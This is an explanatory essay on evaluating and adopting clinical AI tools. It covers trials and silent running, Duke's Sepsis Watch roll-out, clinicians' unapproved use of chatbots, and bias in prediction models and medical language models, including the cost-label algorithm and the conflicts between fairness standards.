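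The usual objection to trials is that they take too long, cost too much and test a product that no longer exists by the time the results are published. This has some force. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. GPT-4o was already an old model when the Kenyan trial was published. England has just begun an even larger breast screening trial, which will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

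The objection about cost is the weakest part of the reply. Ten million pounds for 700,000 women is about £14 each, which is cheap for a programme that may change how a whole country screens for cancer. Trials of software can cost even less, because hospital records already hold most of the data. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised project, run as part of ordinary quality improvement, that tested a sepsis warning system in an emergency department.

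The objection about software versions is stronger, but it applies to some findings much more than to others. LungIMPACT tested version 4.0 of its software, and a later version may well read X-rays more accurately. That would hardly change the result, because even a perfect report produced the moment the X-ray was taken would have saved only 47 hours out of 46 days. Most of the delay came after the report, so the finding will hold until someone shortens those later waits. MASAI's result depends more on the version, because an upgrade changes which women's scans get two readers. A hospital that upgrades therefore has good reason to test the new version on old images before relying on the trial. That test would take weeks, not another five years.

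The GRADE principle does not fit every tool. An ambient scribe is meant to save time without putting errors in the record, not to reduce deaths, so a study that measures time and errors tests the claim that matters. MASAI's strongest finding is that outcomes were no worse and the work was lighter, which would look like failure if better outcomes were required. A sensible rule would be to ask for a randomised trial where a tool changes who gets a treatment, a scan or a second opinion, and where its makers claim that patients will be healthier for it. The sepsis models meet both conditions, and the hundreds of hospitals that run them could have been randomising alerts between wards for years.

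Less demanding designs can answer the other questions. In silent running, the model scores real patients but nobody on the wards sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this for nearly six months before deciding whether to use the tool, and learned how many alerts to expect at each threshold and how the model performed in each kind of unit. Silent running tests local accuracy well, but it can't show how clinicians will respond, and a hospital has to do it before going live. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

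Small hospitals have a harder time validating a model on their own patients. Van Calster and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients who had the event being predicted. In Dutta's study, the two critical access hospitals (small rural hospitals) had 102 sepsis cases between them over the whole period. One such hospital would need about a year to reach the minimum, and by then the model or the patients might have changed. It will have to pool its data with other hospitals or rely on results from elsewhere.

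In a staged roll-out, a hospital introduces the tool ward by ward, ideally in random order. The hospital can compare wards that have the tool with those still waiting for it, and every ward eventually gets it. This costs little more than an ordinary launch, but it requires enough wards for a meaningful comparison.

Almost everyone recommends monitoring, but it is harder than it sounds. A short check can miss slow drift. Dutta and colleagues found no week-by-week changes, but the kidney injury models deteriorated over nine years. Using the tool also changes the outcomes used to judge it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes septic, the records will show a false alarm. Conversely, the usual research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection when a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those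 orders can help make its own prediction appear correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and were partly reassured, since sepsis rates at their sites hadn't risen after the new model was introduced.

A hospital that sees its model's accuracy fall after launch can't tell from that figure alone whether the model is failing or succeeding. To find out, it would have to run a small randomised trial, switching the alerts off for some patients chosen at random and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients.

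## Why some validated tools go unused and some unvalidated ones are used

Adoption, meaning clinicians' routine use of a tool in patient care, is only loosely related to the evidence that the tool works. A regulator can approve a tool, a hospital can buy it and a ward can pilot it, yet a year later no clinician may be using it. Many models that did well in tests have never reached a ward, while Epic's first sepsis model ran in hundreds of hospitals before anyone outside the company had tested it properly.

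### Published models and models in use

The older complaint is that researchers publish thousands of clinical models and hospitals use hardly any of them. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects counts from separate reviews of each stage.

| Stage | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Publication | Nearly 250,000 publications on new clinical prediction models by 2024 |
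| External validation | Reported for fewer than 1% of 10,462 algorithms |
| Randomised trial | 86 trials |
| Use in practice | 56 models, in 37 publications |

Dividing 56 by 250,000 would not give a rate of adoption, because the reviews covered different literatures. The last figure also undercounts the models in use, because a hospital that switches on a vendor's model seldom publishes a paper about it. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) cites a national survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and 79% of those relied on models from the company that supplied their patient record system. So hospitals do adopt models, but mostly ones that come with software they already have.

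Deng and colleagues argue that in many studies, putting the model into use was never part of the research plan. The researchers tested a model on old records, published the result and stopped, even when they had said their aim was to improve care. The gap between publication and use is often called a "translational lag", which Deng and colleagues think is too generous because it implies that the models are on their way and that better engineering or regulation would speed them up.

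The counts alone can't settle this, because a slow process and an abandoned one would both leave few models at the end. But the drop at external validation favours Deng and colleagues' explanation. Getting another hospital's past records for validation can be difficult, but it doesn't require changing a ward's routine or applying to a regulator. Slow hospitals and regulators therefore can't explain why so few algorithms got even that far.

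More time won't bring a model into clinical use if its researchers never planned for that. Before building it, they would have to identify the decision it should inform and who makes that decision. Their incentives discourage this, because they can finish a study of old records on an ordinary research timetable, while a live test needs a hospital's cooperation and may uncover problems that end the project.

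### What goes wrong between the test and the ward

Some predictions give clinicians nothing to act on. Deng and colleagues trace this to researchers predicting whatever outcomes are in the records, whether or not knowing them would change treatment. A prediction can also come too early. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation gives the example of a warning 72 hours ahead about a patient who looks completely healthy. Even a doctor who believed the warning would have nothing to treat. Duke trained its own model to predict sepsis 12 hours ahead.

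An alert can also reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation won't read it, and a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns nothing from it. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed emergency physicians who said a sepsis warning was hard to time because it had to come after they had assessed the patient but before they had made the diagnosis.

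False alarms take up staff time and also lead clinicians to ignore true alerts. If nine alerts in ten are false, ignoring any one of them is usually harmless, and a clinician who has learned this will ignore the true one as well. The number of alerts matters as well as the positive predictive value, because a nurse can check two alerts in a shift even if most are false, but can't check forty.

Data that were complete during development may be missing at the bedside. Developers work from finished records with every blood result, but on a ward the model may have to produce a score before the results are back. Sometimes the data never arrive. Shen, Kann and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Clinician's Guide to the Machine Learning Galaxy* that most record systems keep the report of a genetic test but not the genetic data, so a model that calculates risk from a patient's genes would lack the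 data it needs.

Connecting a model to live records costs money before anyone benefits, and the costs continue afterwards. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe a common split in which one group of engineers runs the data feeds and another runs the model that depends on them. If a laboratory renamed a blood test, the first group might see nothing wrong while the model lost an input. Deng and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance who checks a model's calibration and its performance in different groups of patients, and what happens when either gets worse. If nobody does these checks, a model can deteriorate until staff stop trusting it.

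Clinicians may also reject a tool because nobody can explain its output, but Duke got one into routine use without solving that problem.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In October 2015, clinicians at Duke proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier. The tool, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital on 5 November 2018. Sendak and colleagues, who built it, started from the problem that staff often gave patients only part of the set of recommended early treatments, which American hospitals call a bundle. Between March and August 2018, 1,377 patients developed sepsis in the department, and only 51% of them had antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test within three hours.

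Duke had already tried automatic warnings about deteriorating patients, but they wore out the staff without improving outcomes. The team therefore sent the sepsis alerts to its rapid response nurses, who attend to deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One nurse on each 12-hour shift carried a tablet that showed the emergency department's patients, colour-coded by risk. When a patient met the criteria for sepsis or the model predicted a high risk, the nurse read the chart and phoned the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and followed up on each unfinished item.

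The model ran silently on live data for three months before launch. The team chose a threshold based partly on how many high-risk alerts one nurse could handle, which they estimated at four an hour at most, and clinical leaders checked it by reviewing 50 high-risk cases. The department had about 200 visits a day, and on average about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

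Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses and the emergency doctors had rarely dealt with each other. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them. The developers stayed in the background while clinicians presented Sepsis Watch to their colleagues as a home-grown tool, and nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in any presentation. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes how the team gained trust in these ways without making the model interpretable. The approach got the tool into use, but within months both nurses and doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they knew too little about the model to judge it.

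The eight nurses and seven emergency physicians in those interviews saw the tool differently. The nurses thought it was accurate and enjoyed the detective work. The physicians were less enthusiastic and disliked the interruptions. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and another said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model used some of the clinicians' own actions as inputs, so, like Epic's first model, it could flag cases that doctors already suspected. Four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design the tool, so the interviews may give too favourable a picture.

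To make the calls work, the nurses grouped patients together, avoided shift changes and mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. They also sometimes waited for more results before phoning, which used up some of the time the early warning gave. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such work repair and argue that it is often hidden and undervalued, although the tool would not have functioned without it. Duke responded to the complaints by no longer requiring a call when the doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

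Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting students and trainees. Putting a much simpler model into use had earlier cost an estimated $220,000, and Sendak and colleagues say that Sepsis Watch took significantly more. Later projects could reuse the infrastructure, but a hospital without its own data scientists would have had to pay outsiders for much of this work.

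The evidence that patients benefited is weaker than the evidence that clinicians used the tool. According to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, compliance with the sepsis treatment bundle averaged 28% from 2016 until shortly before the tool's launch and 63% in the two quarters after it. This is a large increase, but there was no comparison group. The model was also introduced together with new training, weekly reports and a nurse who followed up on missing treatment. The nurse might have achieved much of the gain without the model.

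The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The 28% is far below the 51% that Sendak and colleagues found for the three-hour treatments a few months before launch, presumably because compliance was measured differently. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly presents some of Duke's pre-launch figures as improvements caused by the tool.

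Better compliance with the sepsis bundle would not prove that fewer patients died. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which patients whose care fell short of the bundle tended to be older and to have more other illnesses. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality. Duke also planned to measure deaths in hospital, and BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the evaluation as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants, but the pilot results that Duke publicised were about compliance.

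### Tools that clinicians adopt on their own

A doctor who opens a chatbot on a phone avoids almost all the obstacles that Duke spent three years on. The answer comes when the doctor wants it, and no alert interrupts anyone. The doctor types in whatever data the model needs. The hospital pays nothing for integration, and the chatbot company handles maintenance. Convenience therefore explains much of why well-tested models go unused and untested ones spread.

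Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, define "shadow AI" as medical professionals' use of unauthorised AI tools. They came across it by accident when they surveyed 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work, between December 2023 and January 2024. In the free-text answers, many described using ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices. Some used it for second opinions on rare cases, others for letters to patients or to keep up with research. Under European Union rules, software intended for diagnosis or treatment needs a conformity assessment, which ChatGPT hadn't had, so the clinical uses lacked a regulator's approval as well as the hospital's. The survey excluded physicians who didn't use AI, so it can't show how common the practice is.

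In *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 25% of 1,005 British GPs said they used generative AI in their practice, and 71% of those used ChatGPT. Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospitalists at one large teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 28 mainly used OpenEvidence and four mainly used ChatGPT. Among the 36 who used AI, 31 had asked it for possible diagnoses, and the same number had asked for help with choosing tests or treatments. Among the 18 who used no AI, 14 preferred other resources, and seven cited the lack of a hospital-endorsed or integrated tool.

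Nurses seem to be doing the same. Carter surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and July 2026, and 65% had used a generative AI tool for work in the previous year. Only 47% said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, while 33% said it had none and 21% didn't know. The nurses came from a paid online panel in which managers and advanced practice nurses were overrepresented. Forty gave contradictory answers, reporting both no use at work in the past year and weekly clinical use, so the percentages are rough. Employers may have provided some of the tools, so the 65% doesn't measure unapproved use. The policy figures are more worrying, because nurses who don't know whether a policy exists can't follow it.

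These tools are harder for hospitals to test than a risk score. A sepsis model gives one number per patient, which staff can later compare with what happened. A language model answers whatever a doctor types, and the company can replace the model from one week to the next. A hospital can still have specialists check a sample of answers to its own doctors' questions, and repeat the check after each major update. That would take much less work than Sepsis Watch, but a hospital can do it only if it knows which tools its clinicians use.

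### Three questions for a salesperson

Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, imagine a company offering a hospital a tool that recognises deteriorating patients. The tool has regulatory approval, published results that match or beat clinicians, customers in other hospitals and a first-year discount, and a clinician will always make the final decision. Habli and colleagues want clinicians to ask different questions from the ones this pitch answers.

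| The pitch answers | Clinicians should ask |
|---|---|
| Can the tool do a person's job? | Can it help people to do the job better? |
| Is the tool safe? | Is it safe in the way that this hospital would use it? |
| Where does a clinician check the tool's decisions? | How should clinicians and the tool share the work so that decisions are safe? |

On an English ward, a model that predicts deterioration would be compared with NEWS2, the score based on vital signs that nurses already use. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 ignores age, frailty and laboratory results and produces many false positives. A model could include the information that NEWS2 leaves out, but not what a nurse learns by looking at the patient, so it would be a mistake for a company to sell it as a replacement for the nurse's judgement.

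The second question is the most useful for this product. Habli and colleagues note that existing systems already identify many deteriorating patients, but that staff don't always escalate treatment in response. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, the current score flags 80 of them, and half of those, 40 patients, get a timely review. At the same review rate, a new model that flagged 90 would raise that number to 45, and a perfect one would raise it to 50. Keeping the current score but reviewing three quarters of flagged patients on time would raise it to 60. Shen and colleagues also recommend working out what a perfect model would achieve before deciding whether to build one. A ward could do this from its own records in an afternoon or two.

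A tool that only prompts a review does well on the third question, because a clinician still has to examine the patient. If the company added a suggested diagnosis or treatment, the clinician would have to either repeat most of the work to check it, which would cancel the time saved, or accept it largely on trust. Habli and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which the tool handles the cases it can decide with high certainty and clinicians handle the rest without rechecking the tool's decisions. For deteriorating patients, nobody would then look again at those the model had cleared, and few wards would accept that without very strong evidence.

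The questions don't directly cover whose time the alerts will take up or who will pay for maintenance once the discount ends, and these concerns mattered a great deal at Duke.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a tool that works can lead to avoidable deaths. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a model. If the model caused that fall, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year would have about 19 avoidable deaths if it waited a year to adopt it. As at Duke, though, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other changes could account for some of the difference. The model could plausibly have helped, because patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse reported telling the doctor about the alert.

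The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems across 18 studies. It covered alerts of all kinds, so it is stronger evidence for having some sepsis alert than for buying one based on machine learning.

Developers' forecasts deserve more suspicion. The Duke Institute estimated that its model could save eight lives a month. Between March and August 2018, before the tool was in use, 122 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department died in hospital, or about 20 a month. The tool would have had to prevent two in five of those deaths, unless the estimate also covered other parts of the health system.

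Slow approval doesn't stop clinicians from using chatbots. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that it leaves clinicians working around the rules where nobody monitors the results, as they did when they photographed wounds on their own phones and shared the pictures through messaging apps. They don't think faster approval is enough, however. NHS England credits a data platform supplied by the American company Palantir with allowing about 110,000 more patients to have treatment in operating theatres, yet some 60,000 patients withdrew their records from wider use over about four months in 2026. A minister linked the surge in withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role.

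The argument against delay is strongest for a tool that has already shown a benefit in a trial. A hospital can introduce a promising but unproven risk score ward by ward in random order, which lets it start using the score while testing it. Hospitals have less control over when doctors start using chatbots, because many will probably keep asking them questions on their own phones even if the hospital bans them. Quickly approving one chatbot and checking a sample of its answers would at least show the hospital where the tool fails.

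## Bias: when a model is worse for some patients

When a hospital tests a tool on its own patients, it usually gets one figure for all of them, so it can miss a group for whom the tool works much worse. Clinicians call this bias, but they use the word for faults with different causes and remedies. In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018), Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues list thirteen kinds. Many of the cases clinicians raise result from four faults in the data.

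### Four faults in the data

Some models are trained on too few patients from a group to learn what illness looks like in them. A biomedical scientist at the NHS trust studied by Nouis and colleagues said that a laboratory tool under-read certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority populations, so staff had to double-check everything. Adding data from more of these patients can fix this. A developer at the same trust noticed that a system favoured elderly patients and retrained it on balanced data. Accuracy improved, but the developer warned that the skew could return if nobody kept the data up to date.

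Training on more patients doesn't correct errors in the label, which is the item in past records that the model learns to predict. The label may also be a poor measure of what clinicians care about. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of depression in groups whose doctors have often misdiagnosed it. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses will repeat the doctors' mistakes, and more records will make it repeat them more precisely.

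A measurement can also be less accurate for one group. A photograph may show a melanoma less clearly on dark skin than on light skin, even if the model was trained on many images of both. Missing measurements have a similar effect. Patients in isolation for an infection have fewer recorded vital signs, so a model may fail to detect that they are deteriorating. The remedy is a better instrument or a change in ward routine.

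Finally, a model can learn a pattern of past unequal care. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records to decide which patients with chest pain need cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. If doctors have sent African American women for the procedure less often than they should, the model's predictions will count as correct when they repeat those decisions. Someone may be able to replace a bad label with a better one from the same records, but here the records may not contain one, because the women who were not sent never had the procedure that would have shown they needed care.

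An accurate model can also do harm through the way a hospital uses its predictions. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a hospital that predicts which patients could go home soonest and assigns its few case managers to them, to prevent delays. If patients from poor neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, the model will correctly predict this, and the extra help will go to patients from richer ones.

### The algorithm that took cost for illness

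The best-known case of a badly chosen label is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments, which were scarce because they were expensive. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year. Outsiders seldom see how such products work, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital.

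The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure.

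The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm predicted costs, its scores understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. A hospital that checked the tool's calibration by race would have compared the scores with costs and found almost nothing wrong.

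To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model would achieve that increase, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict. The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models in the same way with different labels.

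| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, at the price of a somewhat worse forecast of spending.

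Doctors had the final say on enrolment for most patients, but they hardly changed the proportion who were Black. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see information from each patient's records, but presumably nobody had told them that the scores understated illness in Black patients.

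When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed its label to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new version on past data, and it had not yet reached hospitals when the study came out. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses.

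### Predictions that make themselves true

Char and colleagues note that if clinicians always withdraw care from patients with a certain finding, such as extreme prematurity or a brain injury, a model may predict that the finding is always fatal, and better labels in the records would not fix this.

Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 infants with some finding, and all 100 die, though 30 would have lived with full treatment. A model trained on these records learns that the finding means death. Its predictions will be accurate for the infants the developers set aside for testing and for infants at other hospitals with the same practice. They will also be accurate for next year's infants, because the doctors still withdraw treatment and may now cite the model as a reason. Validation misses this error because it compares predictions with what happened, and the doctors' decision determined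 what happened. The records count the 30 infants who would have lived as deaths, so collecting more records like these only makes the model more certain.

Rajkomar and colleagues describe a more general feedback loop. When a clinician follows a model's wrong recommendation, the recorded treatment matches the recommendation, so the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

Only data from patients who were treated despite the finding can break the loop. A hospital with a different practice may have such patients, or clinicians may agree to treat for a fixed period and record the outcome. Failing that, staff can record which deaths followed a decision to stop treatment, so that developers don't count them as evidence about the disease. Char and colleagues point out that clinicians already consider neurodevelopmental delay when they ration organs for transplant. A model trained on those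 decisions could make a contestable judgement about disabled patients look like a medical fact.

### An average that hides a group

A hospital might test a tool on 100 ill patients, 85 from group A and 15 from group B, and find a sensitivity of 80%.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Found by the tool | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Missed | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 53% | 80% |

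An ill patient in group B is three times as likely to be missed as one in group A. Because group B is small, its results barely affect the overall sensitivity. A tool that found 80 of the 85 ill patients in group A and none of the 15 in group B would also have a sensitivity of 80%.

Such a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If group made no difference, seven or more of the 20 missed patients would belong to group B in only about one test in a hundred. The size of the gap is much less certain, because 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 ill patients for a validation, and the hospital would need nearly 700 in all to have 100 from group B. Few hospitals will quickly reach that number for every group that matters.

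### What to do for a patient in group B

A clinician with a group B patient could ignore the tool, lower its threshold or use it with caution. To compare these choices, suppose 5% of each group are ill and the tool flags 10% of well patients. Among 300 patients in group B, it flags 8 of the 15 who are ill and about 28 of the 285 who are well.

Ignoring the tool wastes good information, because a flagged patient in group B has a 22% chance of being ill (8 of 36), compared with 5% before the alert. The clinician would be right to ignore the alerts only if they were little better than chance, or if answering them took time from checks that would have found more ill patients.

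A lower threshold for group B finds more ill patients but raises more false alarms. Suppose it found 12 of the 15 and flagged 86 well patients instead of 28. The hospital would find four more cases and raise 58 more false alarms, or 14.5 for each extra case. By the net benefit rule, that is worthwhile if staff would act at a 5% risk, which means accepting up to 19 false alarms per case, but not if they would act only at 10%, which means accepting up to nine. Rajkomar and colleagues add that staff who get many false alarms for one group may learn to dismiss its alerts, which would leave those patients worse off than before.

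The number of extra false alarms from lowering the threshold for group B depends on why the tool misses these patients. If the model ranks them correctly but gives all of them scores that are too low, a lower threshold will find many more cases with few extra false alarms. If the model lacks information about them, as with the photographs of dark skin, finding the extra cases will produce many more false alarms. The AUC within group B helps to distinguish these situations. The hospital has to do this work, since a clinician on the ward can seldom change a threshold or calculate an AUC.

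In this example, the clinician's best choice is to be cautious when the tool doesn't flag a patient in group B. Such a patient has a 2.7% chance of being ill, compared with 0.9% for an unflagged patient in group A. The clinician should respond to alerts as usual, but examine unflagged group B patients as if the ward had no tool. This takes no more time than it did before the ward had the tool, but it gives up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

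Clinicians can correct for a model's bias only if the hospital has calculated the figures for each patient group and told them. Without those figures, they can be expected to correct little of it, as the doctors in Obermeyer's study did. Whether an on-screen explanation would alert them to the problem is a separate question.

### Language models and the patient's identity

Researchers can easily test language models for one kind of bias by changing a single word about the patient and asking again. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues wrote 500 emergency department cases. Each had a version with no personal details and 23 versions that labelled the patient by, for example, race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. Nine models answered four questions about every version, on urgency, further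 tests, treatment and mental health assessment, for a total of 432,000 answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients than for patients with no label. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the final study had 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. With that many answers, even trivial differences will be statistically significant, so their size matters more than their significance. Some of the differences were large. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some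 LGBTQIA+ groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

Later models have not necessarily improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 cases with 32 labels. They found no improvement over the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

The effect varies a good deal between models and cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, collected 45,600 responses to 19 cases, using 32 patient profiles. Changing the profile significantly changed how high the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases for Qwen, 11 for Baichuan and five for Ernie. The most extreme result was Qwen's for a patient with a panic attack. The correct diagnosis was among its top three in 98.3% of answers when the patient had little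 education, and in 30.8% when the patient was highly educated.

*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* had a similarly mixed result for nursing. GPT-4 wrote 9,600 care plans for 96 patient profiles. Almost all the plans included communication, education and emotional support, but other content varied systematically with the patients' social characteristics.

Only the label differed in these experiments, so it caused the changes, but some of the changes may not have been errors. Sex was one of the most common reasons for a changed ranking in the Chinese study, and some diseases are more common in one sex. It is much harder to think of a medical reason to give a rich patient a scan but not a poor patient with the same symptoms. In studies that use real patients, bias is hard to identify for a different reason. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities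 in medical large language models* cites one in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of white patients and 62.3% of Black patients. Without the actual death rates, we can't tell whether that gap reflects bias or correct predictions.

Some of the studies in that review reduced bias by rewording the prompt or adjusting the model. A simpler option for a doctor using a chatbot is to leave out the patient's income, housing and identity when they are irrelevant to the question. When they might matter, the doctor can ask with and without them and compare the answers.

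### Compared with whom?

Defenders of these tools say that clinicians are biased too, and that the tools should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. The claim that clinicians are biased is well supported. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research in which physicians judged Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently, and a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The language model experiments test how a model's answers change with the label, but not whether doctors' answers to the same labelled cases would change less.

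A tool can help two groups of patients and still widen the gap between them. Suppose that in the example above, staff without the tool would have found 50 of the 85 ill patients in group A and 6 of the 15 in group B, and that with the tool they find 72 and 8. The gap in detection rates grows from 19 percentage points to 31. Rajkomar and colleagues would count this as a failure of fairness, since they want both groups to benefit similarly and, ideally, the existing gap to shrink. Withdrawing the tool would narrow the gap again, but staff would miss 24 more ill patients, two of them in group B. It seems better to keep the tool and work on its performance for that group.

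A biased model can do more harm than a biased doctor because a product used in hundreds of hospitals repeats the same error in all of them, whereas doctors differ in their prejudices and patients can sometimes find another doctor. But a hospital can test a model on thousands of cases and then change it. Replacing the label a model was trained to predict removed 84% of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and a training course seems unlikely to reduce doctors' bias as much.

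### Leaving race out of the formula

Removing race from a model does not necessarily prevent bias. The cost algorithm had no race input and was still biased. Other inputs can carry the same information. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a person's address often reveals their race with fairly high accuracy.

Removing race from a formula can also do harm. Suppose that, among patients with the same test results, the risk of a heart attack is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and that doctors treat anyone above 15%. If group B makes up 15% of these patients, a formula that ignores group will give everyone an average risk of 11.5%, and doctors will treat nobody, although they should treat the patients in group B. For the same reason, ignoring race would not remove the errors in the Framingham heart scores for nonwhite patients.

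Including race does harm when the label records unequal care. A model trained to predict whom doctors sent for catheterisation will reproduce their neglect of African American women more closely if its inputs identify those women. If the label is a sound measure of illness, including race can correct an error instead. In either case, the hospital needs to record race to check how the tool performs in each group.

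### Why a tool cannot be equal in every way

Even with good data, a tool usually can't be equally fair by every measure. Equal error rates mean that sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group. Equal predictive value means that an alert is equally likely to be right in each group, which is a form of equal calibration. The two are linked by the equation that gives the odds that a flagged patient is ill:

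PPV/(1 − PPV) = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

If the illness is more common in one group and the error rates are equal, the last fraction is the same for both groups, so the positive predictive values must differ. On the two wards in the background section, the same tool's alerts were right 30% of the time on one and only 7% of the time on the other, where the illness was rarer. To reach 30% on the second ward at the same sensitivity, the tool could flag only about 2% of well patients there, compared with 10% on the first. The error rates and the predictive values can both be equal only if the illness is equally common in both groups or the tool makes no mistakes.

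The conflict between fairness standards became famous through a dispute in criminal justice. Loftus and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was equally calibrated across races. Both statements were true, and mathematicians then showed that in general no score can have both equal error rates and equal calibration.

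Someone therefore has to choose, and Rajkomar and colleagues suggest choosing by the kind of harm at stake.

| What to make equal | Where it suits | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Warnings of deterioration, where a missed patient may die | More false alarms in the group with the lower threshold |
| Specificity | Tools that lead to biopsies or other risky procedures | Unequal chances of being found |
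| Positive predictive value | Alerts that staff might learn to dismiss for one group | Unequal error rates |
| Share of patients selected | Decisions where the records reflect past neglect | Procedures for people who don't need them |

Developers can also equalise error rates by making the tool worse for the group it serves better. Rajkomar and colleagues object that this violates the duty to do good, and it is hard to see what patients in either group would gain.

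### What American rules require

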